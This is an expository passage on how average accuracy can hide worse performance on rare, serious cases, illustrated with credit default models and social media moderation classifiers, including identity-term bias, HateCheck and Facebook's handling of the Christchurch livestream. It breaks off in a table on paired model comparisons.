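A credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, often defined as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within the next two years. Most of its inputs come from the borrower's credit file, a record of past loans and repayments. Older models mostly use logistic regression, which converts a sum of the inputs, with fixed weights, into a probability. Newer ones often combine many decision trees, which sort borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages trees built on random parts of the data, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

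Defaults are rare, so accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for Finley's tornadoes. Lenders tend to use AUC instead, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than borrowers who repay. They also look at the default rate among applicants approved at a given cut-off, such as the 80% with the lowest estimated risk.

Both measures count every loan once, although a default on a large loan can cost a hundred times as much as one on a small loan. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a test set from good years contains few such defaults. Neither measure covers creditworthy people the lender refused, sometimes because they had a "thin" file, one with little information.

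### Counting defaults and counting money

Suppose a lender compares two models on the same applicants, with these results:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults on $5,000 loans | 300 | 240 |
| Defaults on $500,000 loans | 5 | 8 |
| All defaults | 305 | 248 |
| Losses if nothing is recovered | $4.0 million | $5.2 million |

The new model prevents 60 defaults on small loans, which saves $300,000, but lets through three more on large loans, which cost $1.5 million. Defaults fall by 57, or 19%, while losses rise by $1.2 million, or 30%.

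Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default by the amount owed and by the share they expect to lose if the borrower defaults. That share can change how two models compare. If the lender could recover 80% of each large loan by selling the borrower's house, and nothing on the small loans, it would lose $2.0 million with either model.

When a lender compares models by money lost, a handful of large loans can decide the result. Three extra defaults could easily be bad luck, so the lender would need many more large loans to be confident that the new model is worse. Losses also measure harm only to the lender. A default on $5,000 may hurt a poor household more than a default on $500,000 hurts a property company, and refusing someone who would have repaid doesn't count as a loss.

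### Why thin files lead to wrong refusals

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied credit scores using the files of 50 million US consumers from 2009 to 2017. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, on mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

One possible cause is the model. It may have learned mostly from the majority, or the law may stop it from using information such as race that would help it fit each group. Another is the data, because some people's files may contain less information about whether they will repay.

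To separate the two, Blattner and Nelson built models from the files of about 365,000 applicants. They used a logistic regression with 35 variables, and a random forest and XGBoost with 219. They trained a separate model for each group, and in another test reweighted the training data so that both groups counted equally. Either change should have narrowed the gap if the model was causing it, but neither made much difference. Reweighting helped rare groups in the image experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, but it can't add information that a credit file doesn't contain.

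Differences in credit files explained much more of the gap. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people who had defaulted before. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by thickness, presence of a mortgage and past defaults. Minority and other applicants had different mixes of these types, which accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap in AUC.

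The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some first defaults never reach the main credit bureaus, but adding data on payday loans didn't narrow the gap. Another explanation is that poorer and minority borrowers have less stable incomes, so their first default is harder for anyone to predict.

A noisy score can lead a lender to refuse good applicants even if it treats everyone's information sensibly. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

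estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average for the group,

where w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. The noisier the score, the more the lender relies on the average.

Suppose true creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is above 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, w is 0.8 and the lender approves 93% of applicants whose true creditworthiness is 2. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers w to 0.45, and the lender then approves only 42% of equally creditworthy applicants.

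They estimate that making scores equally precise would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approval rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it already made economic sense to approve.

Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models had about the same performance gap between groups as their logistic regression, so the newer methods didn't fix the gap, but there is no sign that they made it worse.

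Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, compared credit models before and after an upgrade and found mixed results for borrowers and loans with short or incomplete records. The upgraded model learns how to summarise a borrower's monthly history, instead of relying on summaries chosen by an analyst, such as the highest balance in the past year. On card data from the consumer lender Home Credit, two versions of the learned summaries changed AUC by only about 0.001 on a random sample of clients. They lowered it by 0.002 and 0.003 on clients with short histories, which is at most a very small tail regression. On mortgages with incomplete monthly records, where the older model's AUC was only 0.78, a more elaborate version raised AUC by about 0.06, much more than on mortgages in general.

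### Who gains when a model becomes more accurate

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used US mortgage data to compare traditional default models with machine learning ones. The machine learning models were more accurate overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from them.

Gaining here means getting a lower estimate of risk, not necessarily a more accurate one. A better model will correctly raise its estimates for some borrowers, so a group can lose even if the model makes fewer errors about its members. The result therefore isn't evidence of a tail regression, but it still matters to the borrowers, who may have to pay more or go without a loan.

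Fuster and colleagues considered two ways this could happen. A flexible model might work out a borrower's race from other information, even if the law forbids the lender to use race directly. It might also find more complicated relationships between permitted information and default, which could happen to favour one group. They attributed most of the effect on interest rates to these more complicated relationships.

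### Nobody sees how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. A test set of past loans therefore leaves out everyone they rejected using the old model.

A lender comparing a new credit model with its old one can check whether the people the new model would refuse repaid, if the old model accepted them. It usually has no repayment record for people the old model refused but the new one would accept. These missing cases include both creditworthy applicants whom a better model might approve and applicants who would default on loans that a worse model would approve.

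The German lender Kreditech once granted loans to 1,967 people without scoring them first, which allows an unusual check on its scoring model. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these people defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers accepted in the normal way. Kreditech's normal process accepted 39,579 applications and refused 18,047. If the unscored group was typical of all applicants, the refused ones would have defaulted at about 3.2 times the rate of the accepted ones. So the old model was screening out real risk, but it was probably also turning away many people who would have repaid. If 10% of accepted customers defaulted, for example, about two-thirds of the refused applicants would have repaid.

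Lending to a random sample of applicants shows most clearly whether those normally refused would repay, but the lender has to pay for the extra defaults. Blattner and Nelson used two cheaper methods. One checked whether refused mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. The check leaves out the rest, who are likely to have the thinnest files.

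In the other, they used the fact that US banks approve more loans shortly before regulators examine how well they serve poorer communities. The bank would otherwise have narrowly refused the extra borrowers, so their defaults show how risky applicants near the cut-off are. They are weaker evidence about applicants far below it.

Statistical corrections can also help, though more with testing models than with training them. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that guessing the outcomes of refused applicants and adding them to the training data brought only modest improvements. Correcting the evaluation and using the corrected figures to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

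### A recession is close to a single observation

When unemployment rises or house prices fall, many borrowers get into trouble together. This makes a large set of loans much less informative than it looks. If each of n loans has a probability p of default, and the correlation between any two defaults is ρ, the variance of the observed default rate is

p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the lender adds loans, but the second approaches ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, a lender can estimate the underlying default rate no more precisely from 100,000 loans than from 100 independent ones. If that rate is 2%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, whereas the usual formula for independent loans gives 0.04.

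Testers often split loans at random into a training set and a test set, so both cover the same years. *PDx* (2025) notes that many credit studies do this and warns that it can overstate a model's later accuracy. An out-of-time test is stricter because testers train the model on earlier loans and test it on later ones, as a lender would have to do in practice.

Credit models often perform only slightly worse in out-of-time tests. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), all three models had a somewhat lower AUC on later borrowers, but their ranking stayed the same, and the new model still beat logistic regression by 0.008. That is reassuring about ordinary changes from one year to the next, but lenders can learn little about recessions from a later period unless it contains one.

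### Models trained in a boom and tested in a crash

There is little direct evidence of credit models improving on average while getting worse on rare, high-consequence cases. The clearest comes from Tan's tests on US mortgages from the years around the 2008 financial crisis. In the portfolio of Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, 1.3% of mortgages made in 2004 defaulted, compared with 9.8% of those made in 2007 and 0.4% of those made in 2010.

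Each model used the first 12 months of a loan's history and facts about the borrower to predict whether the borrower would fall 90 days behind in the next 24 months. The baseline was an XGBoost model with six summaries of the payment history. Its AUC was 0.885 in a random split that mixed loans from all years, and 0.857 when Tan trained it on loans made up to 2005 and tested it on loans made from 2007 to 2009.

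Tan then tried several ways of telling the model about the state of the economy. The simplest was to add unemployment and house prices as extra inputs. Another was to use them to adjust how the model summarised each borrower's history. A basic summary of this kind is a running total,

new total = α × old total + this month's arrears,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old trouble fades. In the adjusted version, α and the weight given to arrears can vary with unemployment and house prices. As a check, Tan also let them vary with the calendar date instead. These are the changes in AUC from the baseline:

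| Addition to the baseline | Random split | Trained in the boom, tested on crisis loans |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and house prices as extra inputs | +0.017 | −0.002 |
| Summaries that vary with the date | +0.013 to +0.015 | −0.021 to −0.046 |
| Summaries that vary with unemployment and house prices | +0.014 | +0.015 to +0.021 |

A developer who relied on the random split would have chosen the extra inputs, which made results slightly worse in the crisis. The random split is misleading here because it trains the model on the outcomes of other loans from the same years as the test loans. The model can then use the date or the unemployment rate to identify bad years that were in its training data.

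In the data for a model trained only on the boom, unemployment ranged from 4.4% to 5.6%, but it later rose to 10%. A decision tree treats all values above its highest split the same way, so it handles 10% unemployment as if it were 5.6%. The date was an even worse predictor, because the model extended a trend from the boom years into a period when risk rose and then fell.

Tan trained separate models for the two columns, so the table compares methods of building a model rather than one finished model's results on two kinds of case. The loss from the extra inputs is also tiny, and Tan chose to run that test and the one with dates after seeing the main results. Tan had planned a version of the extra-inputs test with state-level data in advance, and it gave the same pattern.

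Even the successful method could do worse than the baseline on the crisis loans. Tan repeated it with ten combinations of random starting points. The gain on the random split was always between 0.013 and 0.014, but the change on the crisis loans ranged from −0.011 to +0.018, and three of the ten runs were clearly worse than the baseline. The results in the table come from averaging five XGBoost models, which removed the losses. A lender that used a single run could have ended up with a worse model in the crisis through bad luck, and a test on a random split would not have revealed the problem.

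Tan repeated the main test on mortgages from Freddie Mac, a similar company, and found a smaller gain of 0.006 to 0.013 on the crisis loans. Replacing the six original summaries instead of adding to them was less reliable. It raised AUC on the random split in all five runs, but on the crisis loans the results ranged from clearly better to clearly worse, and one run lost 0.027.

These gains may overstate how useful the method would be to a lender choosing among applicants. Much of the improvement came from ranking loans made in bad years as riskier than loans made in better ones. Tan found no reliable improvement among loans made in the same year when using state-level economic data. Some of the training data also would not have been available before the crisis. For example, Tan counted defaults on loans made in December 2005 until December 2008.

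The two mortgage companies also went through the same crisis, so the second test is not evidence about a different recession. Tan's confidence intervals come from resampling loans, so they measure how much the result might change with other borrowers, but not with another kind of downturn.

### Tests during the pandemic and afterwards

The pandemic recession is a weak second test of whether a model can handle a wave of defaults, because default rates stayed close to normal. Tan trained models on mortgages made in 2015 and 2016 and tested them on those made in 2020 and 2021. US unemployment briefly reached 14.8%, but house prices rose and relief measures allowed many borrowers to postpone payments. The default rate was 0.7% for loans made in 2020 and 1.0% for those made in 2021, compared with 0.8% to 0.9% in the training years. The method that had worked in the financial crisis raised AUC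 by only 0.004 to 0.005 at Fannie Mae and brought no reliable gain at Freddie Mac.

Studies of companies mostly favour machine learning. Nocciola and Scaglioni, in *Learning probability of default and stress testing*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in August 2026, compared a random forest with logistic regression on a sample of 10,000 European firms. They trained both on data up to the end of 2019 and predicted defaults in each quarter of 2020:

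| Quarter of 2020 | Random forest AUC | Logistic regression AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.985 | 0.967 |
| Second | 0.974 | 0.927 |
| Third | 0.962 | 0.896 |
| Fourth | 0.948 | 0.877 |

The random forest's advantage grew from 0.018 to 0.071 over the year, the opposite of a tail regression. However, Nocciola and Scaglioni count a firm as in default when its cash and incoming cash don't cover its interest and other financial costs for the quarter. Such a firm may still be paying its bank, for instance by borrowing more. Their scores also give every firm the same weight, however much it owes.

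In a further test, the models forecast the average default rate a year ahead from each quarter of 2021. The last forecast was for the end of 2022, when European interest rates had started to rise. The random forest's typical error was 0.25 percentage points and logistic regression's was 0.31. The random forest's advantage is small and concerns the overall default rate, so it doesn't show which model was better at spotting the firms that higher interest rates would hurt most.

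*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) found that machine learning also beat a traditional credit-rating model during the pandemic in China. The machine-learning models predicted credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding risky bonds. They learned from a moving six-month window of data, so they could adapt as the pandemic went on. This is an easier test than Tan's, which applied models trained on data from the boom to the crisis.

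Other central-bank studies report gains in overall performance. Bolukbas and Tok (2025), in *Machine Learning Applications in Credit Risk Prediction*, found that XGBoost had an AUC of 0.914 on Turkish business loans, 4.9 points above logistic regression. Their data cover 2018 to 2023, but a single AUC for the whole period can't show which model did better in the worst months. At the Bank of Italy, Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio (2026), in *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning*, found that machine learning separated risky firms from safe ones better than the bank's statistical model. They still advised against fully replacing the statistical model, because the new models are harder to interpret.

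Nocciola and Scaglioni cite some contrary evidence from a 2019 study by Beutel and colleagues, in which machine-learning models fitted past banking crises well but did worse than logistic regression at predicting new ones. Banking crises are much rarer than defaults by individual firms, so a flexible model has few examples to learn from and can easily fit details of past crises that don't apply to new ones.

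Supervisors also use hypothetical downturns because there are few real ones to test on. Nocciola and Scaglioni tested both of their models on the adverse scenario from the 2023 stress test of European banks, in which the economy shrinks and borrowing costs rise. The random forest's predicted default rate rose by about 2.5 percentage points to around 7%, close to the level in the financial crisis, while the logistic regression's prediction changed much less. They consider the larger change an advantage, and it does suggest that the random forest would not simply repeat the default rates of good years. But the scenario never happened, so there are no actual defaults to compare with either prediction.

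## Content moderation and the rarest, most serious harms

A social media platform may never learn that its software missed a death threat if nobody reports the post, whereas a bank eventually learns which of its loans went bad.

Platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules. A classifier scores how likely each post is to break a particular rule and flags those that score above a threshold. The platform then removes a flagged post automatically or sends it to a human reviewer. Rosen (2019), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, describes how Facebook divided this work for hate speech. The software removed a post automatically only if it was nearly identical to content reviewers had already removed, or very closely matched a common attack. Reviewers decided the other cases because they are better at judging context. Automatic removal was possible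 only because Facebook had trained its systems on hundreds of thousands of examples or more, and there are far fewer examples of the rarest harms.

### Fewer errors but more grave posts missed

Suppose that 100 of ten million posts are gravely harmful, such as credible threats to kill someone. A classifier catches 99 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless posts. The platform then raises the threshold, which halves the false flags but loses 40 of the catches. The last column shows what would happen if it switched the classifier off:

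| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave posts missed | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total errors | 10,001 | 5,041 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.95% | 99.999% |
| Precision | 0.98% | 1.17% | none |

Raising the threshold improves accuracy and precision but increases the number of grave posts missed from 1 to 41. Accuracy is highest with no classifier, for the same reason that Finley would have scored better by never forecasting a tornado. AUC is the same in the first two columns because only the threshold differs.

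The higher threshold avoids 5,000 false flags but misses 40 more grave posts, so it is better only if missing a grave post is less than 125 times as harmful as flagging a harmless one. Whether it is depends on what happens to flagged posts. If reviewers spend a minute on each one, the higher threshold saves them 84 hours, or about two hours for each additional grave post missed. Few people would accept missing a death threat to save two hours of review. If flagged posts are removed automatically, each false flag silences someone who did nothing wrong, and the case for the higher threshold is stronger.

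Replacing a classifier that performs as in the first column with one that performs as in the second would be a tail regression. The platform could avoid much of the harm by using two thresholds, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for human review. This works only if the platform has enough reviewers to check about 100 flagged posts for every grave one.

### How platforms measure what they miss

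Nobody can label every post on a large platform, so companies publish other measures, such as the proactive rate, which is the share of the content a platform acted on that it found before a user reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 68% to 80% between two reports in 2019 and later passed 97%. But Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate doesn't show how much violating content the company misses. A platform that removes 100 posts and finds 97 of them itself has a proactive rate of 97%, whether it missed ten other violating posts or ten thousand.

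Facebook prefers a measure called prevalence:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content.

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) explains how the company estimates what share of views are of content that breaks its rules. Meta takes a sample of views, and at least two people check the content in each one against the rules. If they disagree, a third person decides. Because Meta samples views instead of posts, a post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person sees.

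Facebook (2019) measures prevalence by views because, it argues, content does harm by being seen. Prevalence also counts violations that nobody reported, which the proactive rate leaves out. The number of views is a reasonable guide to the harm done by insults or gore, but a poorer one for a live broadcast of a suicide attempt, where the outcome may depend on whether one person calls for help in time.

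Meta calculates prevalence separately for each policy, so a fall in bullying can't hide a rise in terrorist propaganda. But within a policy, every view of violating content counts the same. Under the rules on violence and incitement, a view of a vague threat counts as much as a view of a detailed plan to kill someone, so whichever is more common largely determines the prevalence figure.

Prevalence is also hard to measure for the most serious categories. Rosen reports that samples for child sexual exploitation, terrorist propaganda, suicide and self-injury, and illegal sales of drugs and firearms often contained too few violations, or none, for a reliable estimate. Facebook could give only an upper limit, 0.04% of views in the third quarter of 2019. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta put bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.11% to 0.12% of views and terrorist propaganda at "at most 0.05%".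 It published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation, although it acted on 19.8 million pieces of it on Facebook that quarter.

The reported upper limit on prevalence can stay the same while the true prevalence changes severalfold. If reviewers find no violations in n randomly chosen views, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so 6,000 views without a violation are enough to report "at most 0.05%". The true prevalence could rise from 0.001% to 0.004%, four times as many views of terrorist propaganda, and still be far below that limit. In the worked example, if every post gets the same number of views and the platform removes whatever it flags before anyone sees it, a sample of a million views would include on average 0.1 views of grave posts at the lower threshold and 4 at the higher one. Much smaller samples would usually include none at either threshold.

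Overall figures can also hide worse results in small languages. If a language accounts for 1% of views and prevalence in that language doubles from 0.10% to 0.20%, overall prevalence rises by only 0.001 percentage points. Meta rounds its published figures to the nearest 0.01 percentage points, so a rise this small would usually be lost in rounding. Meta also stated in its report for 2021 that the measurement did not cover every language or every part of its platforms.

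### Harmless comments about the wrong people

Researchers have studied wrongly flagged harmless comments more than missed serious harms, partly because harmless comments are easy to collect. Much of the early work concerns Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Perspective's first version gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, trace the problem to training data in which such words appeared mostly in abuse. In their collection of 1.8 million comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse,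 just as an X-ray model can learn to treat a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

They compared the first version with the sixth, for which developers had added harmless comments containing these words to the training data. One test used 77,000 simple sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms, half of them toxic. Borkan and colleagues calculated AUC in several ways. Within the sentences that used a given term, both versions separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.98. The problem appeared only when they paired harmless sentences containing the term with toxic sentences about other groups:

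| | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| "gay" | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| "lesbian" | 0.67 | 0.98 |

An AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. Calculating AUC separately for each group would have missed this, because the first version ranked sentences well within each group but gave sentences about some groups much higher scores than others.

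The sixth version was much better for these words but worse for a few others. A harmless sentence containing "bisexual" scored higher than a harmless sentence about other groups 85% of the time with the first version and 91% with the sixth. The figure also rose for "queer", from 78% to 88%, and for "black", from 76% to 82%. The loss was small in practice because toxic sentences still scored higher than nearly all of these harmless sentences, so a well-chosen threshold would rarely flag the harmless ones.

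On real comments, the sixth version did better for most groups when the comments were short, the length for which the developers had added the most data. It did no better for some groups, including Black and Asian people, and none of the added harmless comments were about those groups. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. The result for the groups left out is closer to a lack of improvement than to a decline on rare cases.

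Dialect can mislead a classifier even when a post doesn't mention any group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets, and estimated from the vocabulary whether each tweet was in African American English or white-aligned English. These are the results for the first collection, which has about 25,000 tweets:

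| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets wrongly labelled "offensive", as a share of those that weren't | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, the dialect in which it more often mislabelled inoffensive tweets. It made errors on only 5.7% of all tweets in that dialect (94.3% accuracy) but wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive ones, so at most about 12% of the tweets can have been inoffensive. Nearly all the others carried the label "offensive" or "hate speech", so a classifier that strongly favoured "offensive" was usually right. Reporting accuracy separately for each dialect would have suggested that speakers of African American English were better off.

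The labels were also unreliable. Sap and colleagues asked people to rate whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). For tweets in African American English, the average rating was 0.55 when raters saw only the text, but 0.44 when they also saw which dialect it was in. A test set labelled by people who don't know the dialect will count some wrongful flags as correct, so a better classifier may appear worse. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of the five collections they examined.

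### Average accuracy on CivilComments

CivilComments, a set of 450,000 online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention, became a standard test of this problem. It is part of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models used on data that differs from their training data. According to *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), testers divide the comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Black or Muslim, into toxic and harmless. This gives 16 groups, and the model's final score is its worst-group accuracy.

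In *WILDS*, a model with standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst group. The average is less informative than it seems because 92% of the 1.8 million comments in the full collection are harmless.

Worst-group training raised the lowest accuracy to 70.0%. Among the methods compared in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, standard training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Switching to it from one of the others would therefore raise average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy, although which group is worst might change.

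In *WILDS*, worst-group accuracy also varied much more between training runs than average accuracy did, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points compared with 0.1. Two versions of a classifier with the same average accuracy could easily differ by several points on their worst group by chance, so a fair comparison needs several training runs of each.

Recent work still shows the gap. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a model whose accuracy was lowest, at 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people. It labeled the other 56% toxic. Its accuracy on harmless comments that mention Muslims was 60.1%.

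All of these are performance gaps, and the groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, not by how much harm it could do. A toxic comment in CivilComments may be an insult or a death threat, so a classifier could improve on all 16 groups and still get worse at detecting threats.

### Tests for particular kinds of hate speech

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests threats separately from other abuse. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate, to learn what classifiers tend to get wrong. They then wrote 29 functional tests, each a set of short English sentences aimed at one ability. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hate, such as direct threats or dehumanising descriptions. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that look similar, such as a denunciation of hate speech that quotes it.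 Five people checked every sentence. Röttger and colleagues then dropped unclear cases and others built from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

They tested two research models and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. The commercial models failed in opposite ways:

| Share classified correctly | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 100.0% | 4.5% |
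| Dehumanising statements | 98.6% | 10.0% |
| Neutral statements that mention a group | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Denunciations that quote hate speech | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Sentences that reject a hateful idea | 3.8% | 96.2% |

SiftNinja recognised six of 133 direct threats, but it could still score higher than Perspective on an ordinary test set. If 99% of the posts were neutral statements and 1% were direct threats, SiftNinja would be 99.0% accurate and Perspective 84.3%. A platform that replaced Perspective with SiftNinja because of that result would miss nearly every direct threat.

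Perspective's results are also a problem for people who oppose hate speech. It flagged most sentences that quoted abuse to condemn it, and nearly all sentences like "no immigrant deserves to die". The model seems to have reacted more to individual words than to the sentence's meaning.

HateCheck can't measure how often a platform makes each mistake, because Röttger and colleagues chose how many sentences of each kind to write. They also left out humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. The sentences average about nine words, with no surrounding conversation. A model that fails on such simple sentences has a serious weakness, but one that passes may still fail on the longer, more ambiguous posts that people write.

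*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Testers can therefore compare two versions of a classifier on, for example, direct threats in Arabic, instead of relying on an average dominated by English. The paper omits the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. Comparisons across languages therefore leave out one of the cases that English-language classifiers handled worst, with Perspective classifying only 28.4% of reclaimed slurs correctly.

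### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. According to the company's own account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), fewer than 200 people watched the video live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. About 4,000 people viewed the original before Facebook removed it. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 others after they appeared.

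The broadcast did not trigger Facebook's automatic detection. Rosen explained that a classifier needs many thousands of examples of the content it is meant to find. Facebook had them for nudity and terrorist propaganda, but he said attacks filmed live by the attacker are "thankfully rare". Video game footage also looks similar to these attacks, and if the software flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might miss a real attack. Rosen said there were millions of live broadcasts a day, so wrongly flagging even one in a thousand would produce at least a thousand false alarms daily.

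Facebook had designed its system for user reports around more common emergencies too. It gave priority to reports about broadcasts that were still live, and to reports about broadcasts that had just ended only if the user reported a suicide risk. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, so the report went through a slower procedure.

This weakness was hard to see in Facebook's other figures. In November 2019, Rosen reported that the company itself found more than 99% of the content it removed that was linked to al-Qaeda, ISIS and their affiliates. When Facebook widened the measure to all terrorist organisations, the rate was 98.5% on Facebook and 92.2% on Instagram. Prevalence would not have revealed the weakness either, because the original video's 4,000 views would be only 0.000004% of 100 billion views.

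Facebook then set out to collect the examples it lacked. In a statement published by Scoop (2019), the company said it was working with US and British officials to obtain camera footage from firearms training. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal document from June 2019 which said that the broadcast had scored relatively low on the graphic violence classifier. Detection had worked only after five minutes of broadcast. With new training data, including police body-camera footage and simulated shootings, the time fell to about 12 seconds.

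That is a large improvement in speed, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the new system would miss or how many game streams it would flag. Gizmodo lists later broadcasts that Facebook's systems failed to catch, including the shooting of a retired police chief. The model did badly on the Christchurch attack, a rare case, because it had hardly any similar cases to learn from, and developers were able to do something about that once they knew what to look for. The failure was not a tail regression, since no earlier system had done better.

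### Meta's case for fewer removals

Platforms reply that wrongful removals also do harm, and that counting only misses will push them to delete too much. In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. By the second quarter, the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

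Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives global figures for the first time. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and removed less than 0.1% by mistake. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion pieces. About one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

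At this scale, a small improvement in precision spares many people from wrongful removals, and the findings on dialect and identity terms suggest that some groups would benefit more than others. But precision measures only the share of removals that were correct, so a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. This happened in the worked example, where precision rose while grave misses increased from 1 to 41.

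Meta says it still concentrates on serious violations and illegal activity, and that prevalence has stayed about the same in most areas. If so, it has done roughly what the two-threshold approach recommends, cutting automatic removals where mistakes do the least harm. The prevalence figures are good evidence for common violations such as bullying, but weak evidence for the gravest categories, because prevalence could rise a lot and still stay below the reported upper limit.

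Even the common categories are hard to compare over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because the company had changed how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affects how they label the samples. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% after adjustments to detection. It then rose to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes this rise to world events. These changes are about as large as the upper limit for the prevalence of terrorist propaganda in 2021.

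The number of child sexual exploitation reports also doesn't measure how much abuse platforms miss. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2 million reports to the US clearing house for such reports in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 2.6 million in the fourth. The increase could mean that Meta caught a larger share of the abuse, that there was more abuse, or both.

Meta is replacing older classifiers with large language models. In one test, the new models detected accounts that impersonate celebrities better than both Meta's existing software and its human reviewers. Meta also credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Both are common violations with plenty of examples to learn from. The results don't show whether the new models are better than the old ones at recognising credible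 threats, or how they compare in less widely spoken languages.

In March 2026, Meta said it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. This could make much larger samples affordable, which would help most with the rarest harms. But the measuring model may miss the same posts as the enforcement model. If both missed the 40 additional grave posts in the worked example, even a check of all ten million posts would find one missed post instead of 41.

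## Comparing the old and new model case by case

When Meta compares prevalence from one quarter to the next, both the posts and the software have changed. Developers can avoid this problem with a paired comparison, in which they run the old and new models on the same cases and compare their answers one by one. For each case, both models are right, both are wrong, only the new one is right (newly right), or only the old one is right (newly wrong). Researchers also call a newly wrong case a negative flip.

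The first worked example had 10,000 cases, 100 of them rare. Its error counts fit many breakdowns, including this one:

| | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,808 | 45 | 8,853 |
| Both wrong | 690 | 15 | 705 |
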